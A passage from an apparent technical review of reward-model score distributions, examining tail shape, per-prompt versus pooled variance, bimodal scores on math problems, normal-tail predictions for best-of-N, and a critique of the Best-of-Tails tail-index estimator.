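- **Too few samples.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had accepted the pilot estimates.
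- **The wrong scale.** For toxicity probabilities, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 at the 95th percentile, which suggests very heavy tails. After conversion to log-odds, it was between −0.18 and 0.00 at the 99th percentile, and the distribution fitted well.
- **A convenient threshold.** Two models seemed to differ in tail shape at one of five thresholds, the 97th percentile, but not at its neighbours.

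Zhou attributes the second false alarm to the upper limit of 1 on probabilities. This limit lowers ξ, so it explains why the estimate for one model fell to −1.01 at the 99th percentile, but it doesn't explain the high positive estimates. Those more likely arose because a small probability is roughly the exponential of its log-odds, and exponentiating a light-tailed variable can produce a heavy tail.

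In a second test, Zhou scored the same completions by their improbability under Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the four models. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit these scores at any threshold tested. The highest scores came from unusual kinds of text, such as code and boilerplate, so the upper tail mixed several populations. A pooled sample of reward scores could have the same problem.

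None of these figures comes from a reward model. The log-odds are the closest comparison because they are also unbounded outputs of a trained network, and Zhou regards their light tails as consistent with what Kwa and colleagues found. Zhou describes that finding as light-tailed reward-model errors, but Kwa and colleagues measured scores. Measuring errors requires a gold reward for the same responses, as in the work of Gui and colleagues, whose tested reward models include Starling-RM-7B-alpha.

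## Score shapes within one prompt and across prompts

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Its four main sections contain 2,985 prompts on chat, safety, coding and mathematics, each with one good and one bad response. Lambert and colleagues mainly reported accuracy but also looked at the shape of the scores. Few reward models had roughly Gaussian scores across the benchmark, fewer had scores centred on zero, and none had both. They left open which distribution would be best for reinforcement learning.

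A centre away from zero means little, because preference training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary. The lack of a Gaussian shape is also hard to interpret. The benchmark deliberately pairs good responses with bad ones, so an accurate reward model may well produce two groups of scores. Many language models, and sometimes people, wrote the responses, so they are not samples from one base policy. Each prompt contributes only two scores, so the histogram mostly compares responses to different prompts.

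### Variance between and within prompts

Write μₓ for the average score on prompt x and σₓ for the standard deviation of the scores on that prompt. The variance of a pooled sample is the sum of two parts:

Var(U) = Var(μₓ) + E(σₓ²).

The total variance of reward model scores is the variance between prompts plus the average variance within prompts. The variance between prompts mixes arbitrary offsets with real differences in quality, since a language model answers some prompts better than others. Only the variance within prompts matters when choosing among responses to the same prompt.

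Suppose the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3 and the scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is 9 + 1 = 10, and differences between prompts account for 90% of it. The top pooled scores therefore belong mostly to fairly ordinary responses to prompts with high averages. If the prompt averages and the scores within each prompt are both normally distributed, the top 1% of pooled scores are on average only 0.84 standard deviations above their own prompt's mean, and one in five responses to a prompt scores higher than that. Best-of-100 on a single prompt selects a response about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

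Pooling can also hide the shape of the scores within prompts. If the scores on each prompt in the same example were exponential instead of normal, they would have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. Within-prompt variance is a tenth of the total, so the pooled scores would have a skewness of 2 × 0.1^1.5 and an excess kurtosis of 6 × 0.1², both about 0.06. A histogram of several thousand pooled scores would look normal.

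Pooled scores can also be heavy-tailed when the scores on each prompt are not. Suppose the scores on every prompt are normal with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. The pooled scores have an excess kurtosis of 2.3. If the inverse variance 1/σₓ² instead follows a gamma distribution across prompts, the pooled scores follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution.

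Pooled data do limit the upper tail on each prompt. If a sample covers N prompts equally, the chance of a score above x on any one prompt is at most N times the pooled chance. A light pooled tail therefore rules out a heavy upper tail on any of the N prompts, at least in the limit. But with 3,000 prompts, this bound is uninformative until the pooled chance falls below 1 in 3,000, and a sample with two responses per prompt contains almost no scores that extreme.

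### Two groups of scores on mathematics problems

Measuring the shape of the score distribution for one prompt takes many responses to that prompt. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) sampled 1,024 responses to each of nine randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. An 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family generated the responses, and the Tülu 3 reward model scored them. They describe the score distributions as bimodal and fit each one with a mixture of two normal distributions with different means and variances. They write that the pattern appeared with all three of their reward models, although the paper describes only two.

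They report no test of the fit. A two-component fit is weak evidence by itself because the procedure returns two components for any data, and two normal curves can approximate a single skewed hump.

Faria and Smith used the mixture to relate best-of-n to optimization with a KL penalty. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ideal policy under a penalty of strength β has normal scores with mean μ + σ²/β and the same standard deviation. Setting this mean equal to the typical highest score among n samples gives the β that corresponds to n. For σ = 1 and n = 1,000, β is about 0.32. Only the centres of the two distributions match, because the spread of best-of-n scores shrinks as n grows. Faria and Smith checked the formulas against simulated normal draws, but this doesn't test whether real scores are normal.

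For a mixture, they apply the formula to the component with the larger variance, reasoning that it dominates the upper tail. This is right in the limit but can be wrong at practical sample sizes. Suppose 70% of responses have scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and 30% have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The wider group makes up most of the responses only above a score of about 8.4, and 8 responses in a million score that high. Best-of-100 would almost always select from the narrower group.

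Faria and Smith suspect that the two groups come from the Bradley-Terry training objective, which they think tends to separate preferred responses from non-preferred ones. But a response is preferred only relative to the one it was compared with, so the same response can be preferred in one comparison and not in another. If quality varied smoothly and people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores that minimize the loss would vary smoothly too. Training on pairs widens the gaps between better and worse responses, but it does not by itself create two groups.

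A simpler explanation is that answers to GSM8K problems are either correct or incorrect. A reward model that can partly recognize correct answers would give them higher scores on average, whatever its training objective. Faria and Smith do not split their histograms by correctness, so their data leave both explanations open. Several tests could separate them:

| Test | If preference training causes the two groups | If correctness causes them |
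|---|---|---|
| Problems that the model always solves | Two groups remain | One group remains |
| Size of the higher-scoring group | Need not match the share of correct answers | Roughly matches it on each problem |
| Prompts with no single right answer | Two groups are still common | Two groups are less common |
| Reward models trained on numerical ratings of the same answers | Two groups disappear | Two groups remain |

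One of the reward models was uninformative for the first two tests because Faria and Smith trained it specifically for mathematics, on pairs chosen using the known answers, so the preferred responses were also the correct ones. The Tülu 3 reward model is more informative because its training data cover general preferences.

Even if correctness explains the two groups, the highest-scoring answers may still be wrong. When Faria and Smith selected the highest-scoring of 1,024 Tülu 3 responses to each GSM8K problem, the answer was correct 74.3% of the time. The most common answer among the 1,024 responses, chosen without the reward model, was correct 86.3% of the time.

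### Correct answers, incorrect answers and long lower tails

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) split scores by correctness. BEACON is a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses to a prompt. It assumes that the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance, updates its estimates after each response, and stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies another sample.

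To check the assumption, Wan and colleagues plotted scores from the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Scores for correct and incorrect answers each formed a single, roughly bell-shaped hump. Correct answers had a higher mean score, and the two spreads differed. This fits the simpler explanation for Faria and Smith's two groups.

However, both histograms pool answers to many prompts, so their normal shape and the gap between their means could both come mainly from differences between prompts. For example, a reward model might give correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt the same average score, 2 on easy prompts and −2 on hard ones. If the language model is right 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, and there are as many easy prompts as hard ones, correct answers will average 1.6 and incorrect answers −1.6. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) later compared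 correct and incorrect answers on a much larger scale.

Wan and colleagues also show the scores for two individual questions. One distribution looks approximately normal, and the other consists mostly of high scores with a few much lower ones, a pattern they call "occasional". They judged both shapes by eye, and two questions are too few to tell how common either shape is.

A long lower tail may be the same mixture that Faria and Smith saw, with one group much smaller than the other. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for incorrect answers and mean 4 for correct answers, with standard deviation 1 in both groups. The table compares the true expected highest score among 32 responses, calculated directly, with the expected highest score under a single normal curve that has the same mean and variance as all the scores on the prompt.

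| Share of correct answers | Skewness | Best of 32 under one normal curve | True best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −1.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 5% | +1.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

On the easy prompt, the few incorrect answers form a long lower tail. They inflate the standard deviation, so the normal curve predicts a higher top score than sampling will find. On the hard prompt, the few correct answers form a long upper tail, and the normal curve predicts too low a top score. The middle row has no skew, but its prediction is still 0.8 points too high.

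Wan and colleagues' BEACON handles low outliers by replacing any new score in the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution with the current mean when updating its estimates. This limits the inflated variance on easy prompts but doesn't help on hard prompts, where stopping early could mean missing the rare correct answer.

Both papers invoke the central limit theorem to explain why scores should be roughly normal. The theorem applies to sums of many nearly independent random terms. A reward model's final layer adds up thousands of numbers, but they all depend on the same response and can vary together. If the argument held, the scores for each GSM8K problem would also form one normal curve, but Faria and Smith saw two. Whether scores are normal therefore has to be measured.

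### Offset, scale and noise

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use a model of reward scores that treats prompts as different in more than their offsets. They write the score of response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = sₓ · u(x, y) + dₓ + η(x, y).

Here u is true quality, which takes whole-number values, so many responses can be equally good. The offset dₓ and the scale sₓ depend on the prompt. The noise η has a fixed value for each prompt and response, and its spread can differ between prompts. It looks random only because the responses are sampled randomly, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

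The same KL penalty allows far more optimization on prompts whose scores are more spread out, and the difference in spread may have nothing to do with how much the responses vary in quality. For normal scores with standard deviation σₓ, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of σₓ²/(2β²) from the base policy. At β = 1, this is 2 nats for a prompt with σₓ = 2 and 0.125 nats for one with σₓ = 0.5.

In their main analysis, Viswanathan and colleagues assume the noise is uniform between −sₓ/2 and sₓ/2. With this limit, a better response always scores higher than a worse one, but equally good responses get different scores. They also extend the results to Gaussian noise.

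One of their examples breaks the limit. The prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and several answers are correct because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, an open reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

Viswanathan and colleagues also measured this on a subset of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench in which a prompt can have several acceptable answers. They rescaled the scores on each prompt and treated two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 0.10 on the new scale, or about 10% of the spread on that prompt. For each of four reward models, the table gives the percentage of the time that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one by more than this margin, and the percentage of the time that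 two correct or two incorrect answers had equal scores.

| Reward model | Correct answer clearly ahead | Same kind of answer, equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

These reward models separate correct from incorrect answers well, but they give different scores to more than half of the pairs that should tie. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since one wrong answer can be worse than another.

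The percentages are close to what the uniform noise model implies. With two quality levels and the largest noise the model allows, the scores on a prompt span at most 2sₓ, so a margin of 10% of that range is 0.2sₓ. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one by more than the margin in 1 − 0.2²/2 = 98% of pairs, and two equally good answers tie in 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Many other noise distributions would give similar percentages, so the agreement does not establish that the noise is uniform. Rescaling each prompt's scores removes the prompt's offset and scale, so these percentages don't measure how much either varies between prompts.

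Viswanathan and colleagues also do not measure whether scores are normal, and cite *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* on that point. The normal distribution in their algorithm describes how the score of a single response changes when they switch off random parts of the reward model and score the response again. They use four such scores to estimate the score's uncertainty, and then treat responses whose scores are probably close together as ties. Their theory assumes that noise has the same variance at every quality level, which they acknowledge is probably not true.

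### What a normal curve for each prompt can describe

Fitting a separate normal curve to each prompt's scores removes the largest problem with pooled scores, because the mean and standard deviation account for that prompt's offset and scale. It can also be good enough for selecting among a modest number of responses. On mathematics problems answered by the language model Qwen2.5-7B, BEACON reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 responses per problem, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32 with the same reward model. But BEACON never draws more than 32 responses, so this result depends little on high scores rarer than the top few percent.

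A single normal curve fits the scores poorly when the responses form distinct groups, and the direction of the error depends on how often the language model is right. Separate curves for correct and incorrect answers are more plausible on tasks with checkable answers, but neither Faria and Smith nor Wan and colleagues tested them within prompts. Separate curves would also leave the extreme upper tail uncertain, even with 1,024 responses to a prompt.

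Rescaling each prompt's scores before pooling them does not fully solve the problem either. With only two responses per prompt, as in RewardBench, subtracting the mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation always gives 0.71 and −0.71, unless the scores are equal. With many responses per prompt, opposite skews can cancel. In the mixture example above, pooling equal numbers of prompts with 95% and 5% correct answers would give a skewness of zero after rescaling, although each prompt's scores are strongly skewed. Normality therefore has to be tested one prompt at a time, with enough responses to each. The standard error of skewness is about 0.4 with 32 responses and 0.08 with 1,024.

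## Li, Qian and Mou: an irregular distribution with a Gaussian upper tail (2026)

Best-of-n depends mainly on the highest scores, so a normal curve can be useful even if it fits only the upper tail. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) assume that the upper tail of each prompt's scores follows a normal curve, whatever the shape of the rest. The curve's mean and standard deviation can differ from those of the full set of scores. The evidence for this assumption comes from this paper, which is about training, and from their earlier study of search methods for finding high-scoring responses.

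The bulk of the distribution is also irregular in other measurements. *AdaBoN* (2025) describes per-prompt score distributions as mostly smooth, sometimes skewed, with a few peaks. Normal and skew-normal curves fitted to all the scores mostly did worse than kernel density estimates, which place a small bell curve on each observed score. Unlike a fitted normal tail, however, a kernel estimate cannot predict the best score among 1,000 responses from a sample of 50, because it puts almost no probability far above the highest observed score.

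### Fits to the top fifth of the scores

Li, Qian and Mou measured how scores vary among completions of the same partial answer. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, wrote the first 100 tokens of an answer to a problem from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It then completed that opening repeatedly, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the results. The researchers collected 5,000 scores for each of two openings. They fitted a normal curve to all 5,000 and a truncated normal curve (the part of a normal curve above a cut-off) to the top 20%. They judged each fit by the R² of its Q-Q plot.

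| Opening | R², all scores | R², top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| Example 2 | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

They also plotted histograms for nine more openings, from randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems. The bulk was often skewed or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted to the top 20% followed the tail in all nine. They judged these nine fits by eye.

The R² of a Q-Q plot is the squared correlation between the sorted scores and the matching values of the reference distribution. Both lists are in increasing order, so the correlation is high even when the reference distribution is wrong. For example, a uniform distribution has an R² of 0.955 against a normal reference. The next table gives the R² against a normal reference for three tail shapes, calculated directly for a very large sample.

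| True shape | Top 20% | 80th to 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of log scores 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The two tail fits in the search study, at 0.996 and 0.999, are therefore some evidence against an exponential or heavier tail, but the margin is small and the fits cover only two openings. The Anderson-Darling test is a more formal check that gives extra weight to the tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies it to reward scores.

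The training paper covers many more prompts but uses a weaker test. For each of 500 instruction-following prompts, Li and colleagues fitted a line to the Q-Q plot between the 80th and 99th percentiles. For the base policy, the median R² was 0.980, and 82% of prompts reached 0.95. They call this strong linearity, but a median of 0.980 is compatible with normal, exponential and lognormal tails. An exponential tail would give about 0.99 over the same range in a large sample, and sampling noise lowers R² for any shape. Only about 49 of the 256 scores per prompt fall in this range. The range also leaves out the top 1% of scores, which matters most for large n.

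### From the truncated tail to the expected maximum

The mean and standard deviation of the top scores are not those of the full normal curve, because truncation raises the mean and narrows the spread. The size of both effects is known for a normal distribution, so the method can reverse them:

1. Keep the top share α of the sampled scores, and calculate their mean M and standard deviation S.
2. Find z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Let φ(z) be the standard normal density at z, and calculate λ = φ(z)/α and δ = 1 + zλ − λ².
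3. For a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail has mean μ + λσ and variance δσ². The estimates are therefore σ = S/√δ and μ = M − λσ.
4. The predicted best of N responses is μ + σ·e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

The function e(N) grows slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that increasing N from 8 to 1,024 draws multiplies e(N) by only 2.3.

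For the top 20%, z is 0.84, λ is 1.40 and δ is 0.219. If the ten highest of 50 scores have a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4, then σ = 1.4/0.468 = 2.99 and μ = 6.2 − 1.40 × 2.99 = 2.0. Since e(1,000) is 3.24, the predicted highest score among 1,000 responses is 2.0 + 2.99 × 3.24 = 11.7.

The other 40 scores do not enter the calculation. If 15 of them were failed answers with scores around −8, the average score would be much lower but the prediction would still be 11.7. Ignoring the bulk introduces almost no error when N is large, because the bulk determines the maximum only if every response falls outside the tail. With a tail of 20%, the chance of that happening with 50 responses is about 1 in 70,000.

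However, the prediction is sensitive to S. In the example, it equals M + 3.94·S, so an error of 0.3 in S changes it by 1.2 points, and errors that large are common with ten scores. With 1,000 tail scores, as in the two large samples, the prediction's typical sampling error falls to about 0.2 points.

The researchers' search method works with small samples. It tries several openings, predicts the best score each could reach, and spends the remaining budget on the most promising one. For a total budget of 100 to 1,000 responses, it estimates each opening's tail from 20 to 65 completions, so the top 20% contains only 4 to 13 scores. It still helped. With a budget of 500 responses per problem, choosing openings by their predicted maximum gave a total reward of 91.2 over the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average score. This shows that spread is worth estimating, but a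 tail of another shape could produce the same advantage. (The study's other totals are hard to use, because it reports both 247.1 and 337.9 for best-of-1,000 with the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems.)

The training method estimates the tail from the top 16 of 64 responses and gives more weight to responses that would raise the predicted best-of-N score. Li and colleagues found that training with N = 128 improved the best-of-512 score by 1.52 points over standard training, while training with N = 512 improved it by only 0.46. With exact tail estimates, N = 512 should have done at least as well, since it matches the evaluation. They attribute the difference to the small sample, because a larger N amplifies errors in the estimated spread.

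### A test against observed maxima

Predicting the average score of the best of N responses is a stricter test of the upper tail than a Q-Q plot, because a small error in the tail's shape causes a larger prediction error as N increases. The training paper reports these averages for N up to 256 in several settings, so this test is possible.

If each prompt has a normal upper tail, its expected best-of-N score is μ + σ·e(N). The average over prompts is then linear in e(N), even if μ and σ differ from prompt to prompt, so the average scores at two values of N are enough to predict the others. In the first setting below, the average score was 9.80 for best-of-32 and 11.03 for best-of-64, while e(N) rose from 2.07 to 2.34, so the average σ is about 4.49. Since e(256) is 2.83, the predicted best-of-256 score is 13.2, and the observed score was 13.3.

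The table repeats this calculation for five settings. It also gives predictions from an exponential tail through the same two points, and from a single normal curve based on the averages for one response and for best-of-2. All the policies had been trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Each observed value is an average over 250 prompts.

| Setting | Normal curve for all scores | Exponential tail | Normal tail | Observed best of 256 |
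|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, UltraFeedback prompts | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Llama 1B, helpful-dialogue prompts | 20.4 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama 1B, UltraFeedback, different reward model | 9.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, UltraFeedback | 23.1 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

The normal tail predicts the observed score to within 0.1 points in every setting. The exponential tail's predictions are 0.2 to 0.4 points too high in all five. Sampling error is roughly 0.1 points, so one row alone would not be decisive, but the exponential tail's errors all have the same sign. In the first setting, the data extend to best-of-512, where the normal tail's prediction and the observed score are both 14.2.

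The single normal curve overshoots by more than 2 points for the 1-billion-parameter model but by only about 0.4 for the two larger ones. Distinguishing the irregular bulk from the normal tail therefore matters most for the small model, which generated the search study's AIME samples.

These results are also evidence against the much lighter tail in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025), which takes the exponential of each score and fits a shifted exponential distribution to the values above the median. On the original scale, the chance of a score above u falls roughly as exp(−c·exp(u)) for some constant c, which is faster than any normal tail. If the tail had this shape, going from best-of-64 to best-of-256 could add only about 0.3 points, but the observed gains were 1.1 to 2.6 points. The distribution might still suit a reward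 model with a narrower range of scores, because taking exponentials makes the fit depend on the units of the score.

### How far the evidence reaches

The AIME samples are answers to mathematics problems from one small generator, scored by one reward model. The best-of-N data add instruction-following prompts and two larger generators, but both reward models belong to the Skywork V2 family. Aouad and colleagues found clear departures from normality in the tails of gold scores for individual prompts. However, they compared the tails with a normal curve for all the scores, so a different normal curve might still fit the highest scores.

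A normal upper tail for each opening also does not guarantee a normal upper tail for the whole prompt. A prompt's score distribution mixes the distributions of all its possible openings, and the search study allows their standard deviations to differ. The widest distributions dominate at higher scores, as in the two-group distributions that Faria and Smith fitted, so the mixture's upper tail can be heavier than that of any single normal curve fitted to lower scores. The best-of-N results use whole prompts and show no heavier tail up to N = 256, but they are averages, so a heavier tail on some prompts could cancel a lighter one on others. Only prompt-by-prompt estimates like those of Hsu, Lei and Chen can detect this.

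The sample size also limits the evidence about the extreme upper tail, since only five of the 5,000 scores are in the top thousandth, compared with 1,000 in the top fifth. A KL penalty kept the GRPO policies in the table near the base policy.

All of these measurements are of the proxy reward U. In the search study, the researchers treat the reward model's score as the true objective and leave errors in the reward model to future work. They use total reward as their main measure of success, although AIME answers can be checked. In the training paper, a separate language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, preferred the tail-trained policy's best-of-128 responses to the GRPO policy's on 60.8% of 250 prompts. This comparison does not provide a gold reward for each response, so it cannot show the shape of the error distribution.

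As with Kwa and colleagues' samples, inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores would require an assumption about how error and quality are related.

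## Hsu, Lei and Chen: tail shape that varies by prompt (2026)

An average over many prompts can hide prompts whose scores have unusual upper tails. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a tail index for each prompt and use it to decide how strongly to favour high scores. They select more cautiously when a prompt's tail is "heavy", a term they don't use in its usual sense. Their estimates depend on a maximum score that they have to assume.

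### A power law below the maximum

Hsu, Lei and Chen divide each score by a maximum, R_max, so that the rescaled scores r lie between 0 and 1. They then model the gap to the maximum, G = 1 − r, as

P(G ≤ g) = g^(1/κ), for g between 0 and 1.

The index κ sets how closely responses crowd towards the top of the range:

- At κ = 1, scores are uniform, and 1% of responses score above 0.99.
- At κ = 0.1, the chance of a score in the top half of the range is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The average score is 0.09.
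- At κ = 10, 63% of responses score above 0.99.

"Heavy-tailed" here means a large κ, with many responses near the maximum. Every distribution in this family is bounded and therefore light-tailed under the standard definition. The name comes from 1/G, which follows a power law with exponent 1/κ and is heavy-tailed for any κ.

The model is a special case of the generalized Pareto distribution, with tail index ξ = −κ. Hsu, Lei and Chen describe a tail as heavier when κ is larger, but a larger κ means a more negative ξ, which is usually described as a shorter tail. For example, Zhou estimated a ξ of −1.01 for toxicity probabilities, and 14% of the top 1% of completions had probabilities above 0.9, close to the limit of 1. The corresponding κ would be about 1, a fairly heavy tail in Hsu, Lei and Chen's terms. Large values of κ therefore don't contradict Kwa and colleagues' finding of light-tailed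 scores, or the Gaussian upper tails in Li, Qian and Mou's search study, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026).

### Estimates for 500 prompts

To estimate κ, sort the gaps from the smallest up, G₁ ≤ G₂ ≤ …, and choose how many of the top responses to use, K. The estimate is

κ̂ = (1/K) · [log(Gₖ₊₁/G₁) + log(Gₖ₊₁/G₂) + … + log(Gₖ₊₁/Gₖ)].

This is the standard Hill estimator applied to 1/G. It estimates κ because 1/G has a power-law exponent of 1/κ. The formula uses only the top K scores and the next one, so the model needs to hold only near the top of the score range.

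Hsu, Lei and Chen estimated κ for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions that imitate ordinary chatbot requests. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated the responses, and the proxy was Llama-RM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each estimate used the K highest scores among 1,024 responses, with K set to the square root of the sample size, which is 32.

They describe the estimates as ranging from light tails to heavy ones. The median estimate was probably about 0.1, because their rule sets the reference value κ₀ to the median and they used 0.1 for these prompts. A value of 0.1 is compatible with a normal upper tail, because if a prompt's scores are normal and R_max is about six standard deviations above their mean, the 32 highest of 1,024 scores give a κ̂ of about 0.1.

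The full study used three more reward models, including the OpenAssistant model whose scores Kwa and colleagues had measured. The appendix compares selection methods for 40 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, but the only further information it gives about κ is the median for one combination. The evidence that tails vary between prompts therefore comes mainly from AlpacaFarm.

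### Sampling error and real differences

The relative standard error of κ̂ is 1/√K, or about 18% for K = 32. If the true κ is 0.1, 95% of estimates fall between 0.068 and 0.138. Across 500 prompts that all had a κ of 0.1, noise alone would typically produce estimates from about 0.055 to about 0.16, a threefold range.

If the power law holds, the spread of the estimates shows how much of the variation is real. Sampling error would account for half of the variance if the standard deviation of the 500 estimates were 25% of their mean, but only an eighth if it were 50%. Hsu, Lei and Chen give the formula for the standard error in their appendix but don't use it to separate noise from real differences. Their data would also allow a direct check, because they generated 12,600 responses to each AlpacaFarm prompt, enough for twelve separate estimates of κ.

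The 18% figure also assumes that the maximum score, R_max, is known. If R_max has to be estimated from the same data, the estimate of the tail's shape is much less precise. With 32 scores above the threshold and ξ = −0.1, the standard error of a generalized Pareto estimate of ξ is about 0.16, compared with 0.018 for κ̂.

According to Zhou's sample-size formula for an unknown maximum, a test needs about 1,570 scores above the threshold in each of two samples to detect a difference of 0.1 in tail shape (ξ) 80% of the time. With 32 such scores in each, the smallest difference it would detect that often is about 0.7.

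Smaller samples make κ̂ even noisier. With 50 responses, K is 7 and the relative standard error is 38%. Hsu, Lei and Chen acknowledge that estimates can be unreliable below 50 responses, but argue that about 50 are enough because they only need to classify the tail roughly.

### The assumed maximum

An error in R_max can change κ̂ far more than sampling error does. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so that κ = 1, but R_max is set to 1.1. Every gap is then 0.1 too large. For the top 32 of 1,024 scores, the gaps run from about 0.10 to 0.13 instead of from 0 to 0.03, and κ̂ falls from 1 to 0.13. A 10% error in R_max therefore makes a tail that is fairly heavy by Hsu, Lei and Chen's definition look light. If R_max is too low, some gaps can be negative, and their logarithms don't exist. The highest score observed on a prompt can't be used as R_max, because its gap would be zero and κ̂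 would be infinite.

Like the standard Hill estimator, κ̂ is sensitive to shifts in the data. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) shows that a shift biases the Hill estimate and also makes it noisier, because the data follow a power law over a shorter range.

When all the top scores are far below R_max, κ̂ is approximately

(average excess of the top K scores over the next one) / (distance from that score to R_max).

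The numerator measures the spread of the top scores and the denominator measures their position, but neither measures the shape of the tail. Two prompts whose score distributions have the same shape can therefore have different values of κ̂.

Preference training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, but the zero point affects κ̂. Suppose one R_max applies to every prompt, and each prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation 1. If R_max is 10 points above a prompt's mean, κ̂ is about 0.050. Adding 3 points to every score on the prompt raises κ̂ to 0.082, and subtracting 3 points lowers it to 0.036. Neither shift changes the ranking of the responses or the shape of the tail. Real differences between the 500 estimates could therefore come partly from differences in offset.

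### Prompts with two groups of scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen acknowledge that a distribution with several peaks can mislead the estimator. This is a practical concern because Faria and Smith found two groups of scores on mathematics problems, and three of the four datasets in *Best-of-Tails* consist of questions with right and wrong answers.

Suppose that scores are normal with standard deviation 1, that their mean is 0 for incorrect answers and 4 for correct answers, and that R_max is 8. The table gives the κ̂ that the top 32 of 1,024 scores would produce on average, calculated directly. The last column gives the resulting α for κ₀ = 0.1. The setting α controls Hsu, Lei and Chen's selection rule and runs from 1 (bold) to 2 (cautious).

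| Share of correct answers | κ̂ | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| 3% | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 1.70 |

The highest κ̂ occurs when the language model is rarely right. When 3% of its answers are correct, the 32 highest scores span most of the correct answers, so they are widely spread. The rule selects most cautiously in this case, although the top-scoring response is almost certain to be correct. It selects least cautiously on the prompt with no correct answers, where selection can't help.

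### From tail shape to selection

The selection rule in *Best-of-Tails* samples N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · r/β]^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀).

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. As α approaches 1, the weights approach exp(r/β), which strongly favours the highest scores when β is small. At α = 2, the weights are 1 + r/β. The weights therefore change from exponential to linear in the score as κ̂ grows.

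Hsu, Lei and Chen justify this with an upper bound on how much gold reward a selection rule loses. One term is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, multiplied by a distortion factor, √E(w²)/E(w), where w is the weight on each response. They argue that heavy tails make this factor grow very large under exponential weights when β is small.

The argument relies on an approximation that fails for small β, because it keeps only the first two terms of a series in G/β and the later terms are then large. For large κ, they approximate the factor as 1 + 1/(4β²κ). At κ = 10 and β = 0.01, a value they used in an experiment, this gives 251, while a direct calculation gives 1.25. At κ = 0.1, a light tail in their terms, the direct calculation gives about 160,000. The factor is small for large κ because most responses already score near the maximum, so favouring high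 scores hardly changes which ones the rule selects. The bound therefore doesn't support their claim that heavy tails need more caution.

For ordinary best-of-n, κ doesn't affect the distortion. With no tied scores, the factor is n/√(2n − 1) for any distribution, or 22.6 when n = 1,024. Replacing every gap G with G¹⁰ multiplies κ by 10 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n still selects the same responses. κ can predict overoptimization under best-of-n only if κ measured on the reward model's own scale happens to be associated with errors among the top scores.

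The experiments provide indirect evidence of such an association. Gold reward was answer correctness on two mathematics datasets and a set of multiple-choice questions, and a second reward model's score on AlpacaFarm. Hsu, Lei and Chen compared their adaptive rule with best-of-n, exponential weights, and a cautious method that uses linear weights, for up to 1,024 responses. They report that their rule avoided the late decline in gold reward seen with the bolder methods and often reached a higher peak than the cautious one.

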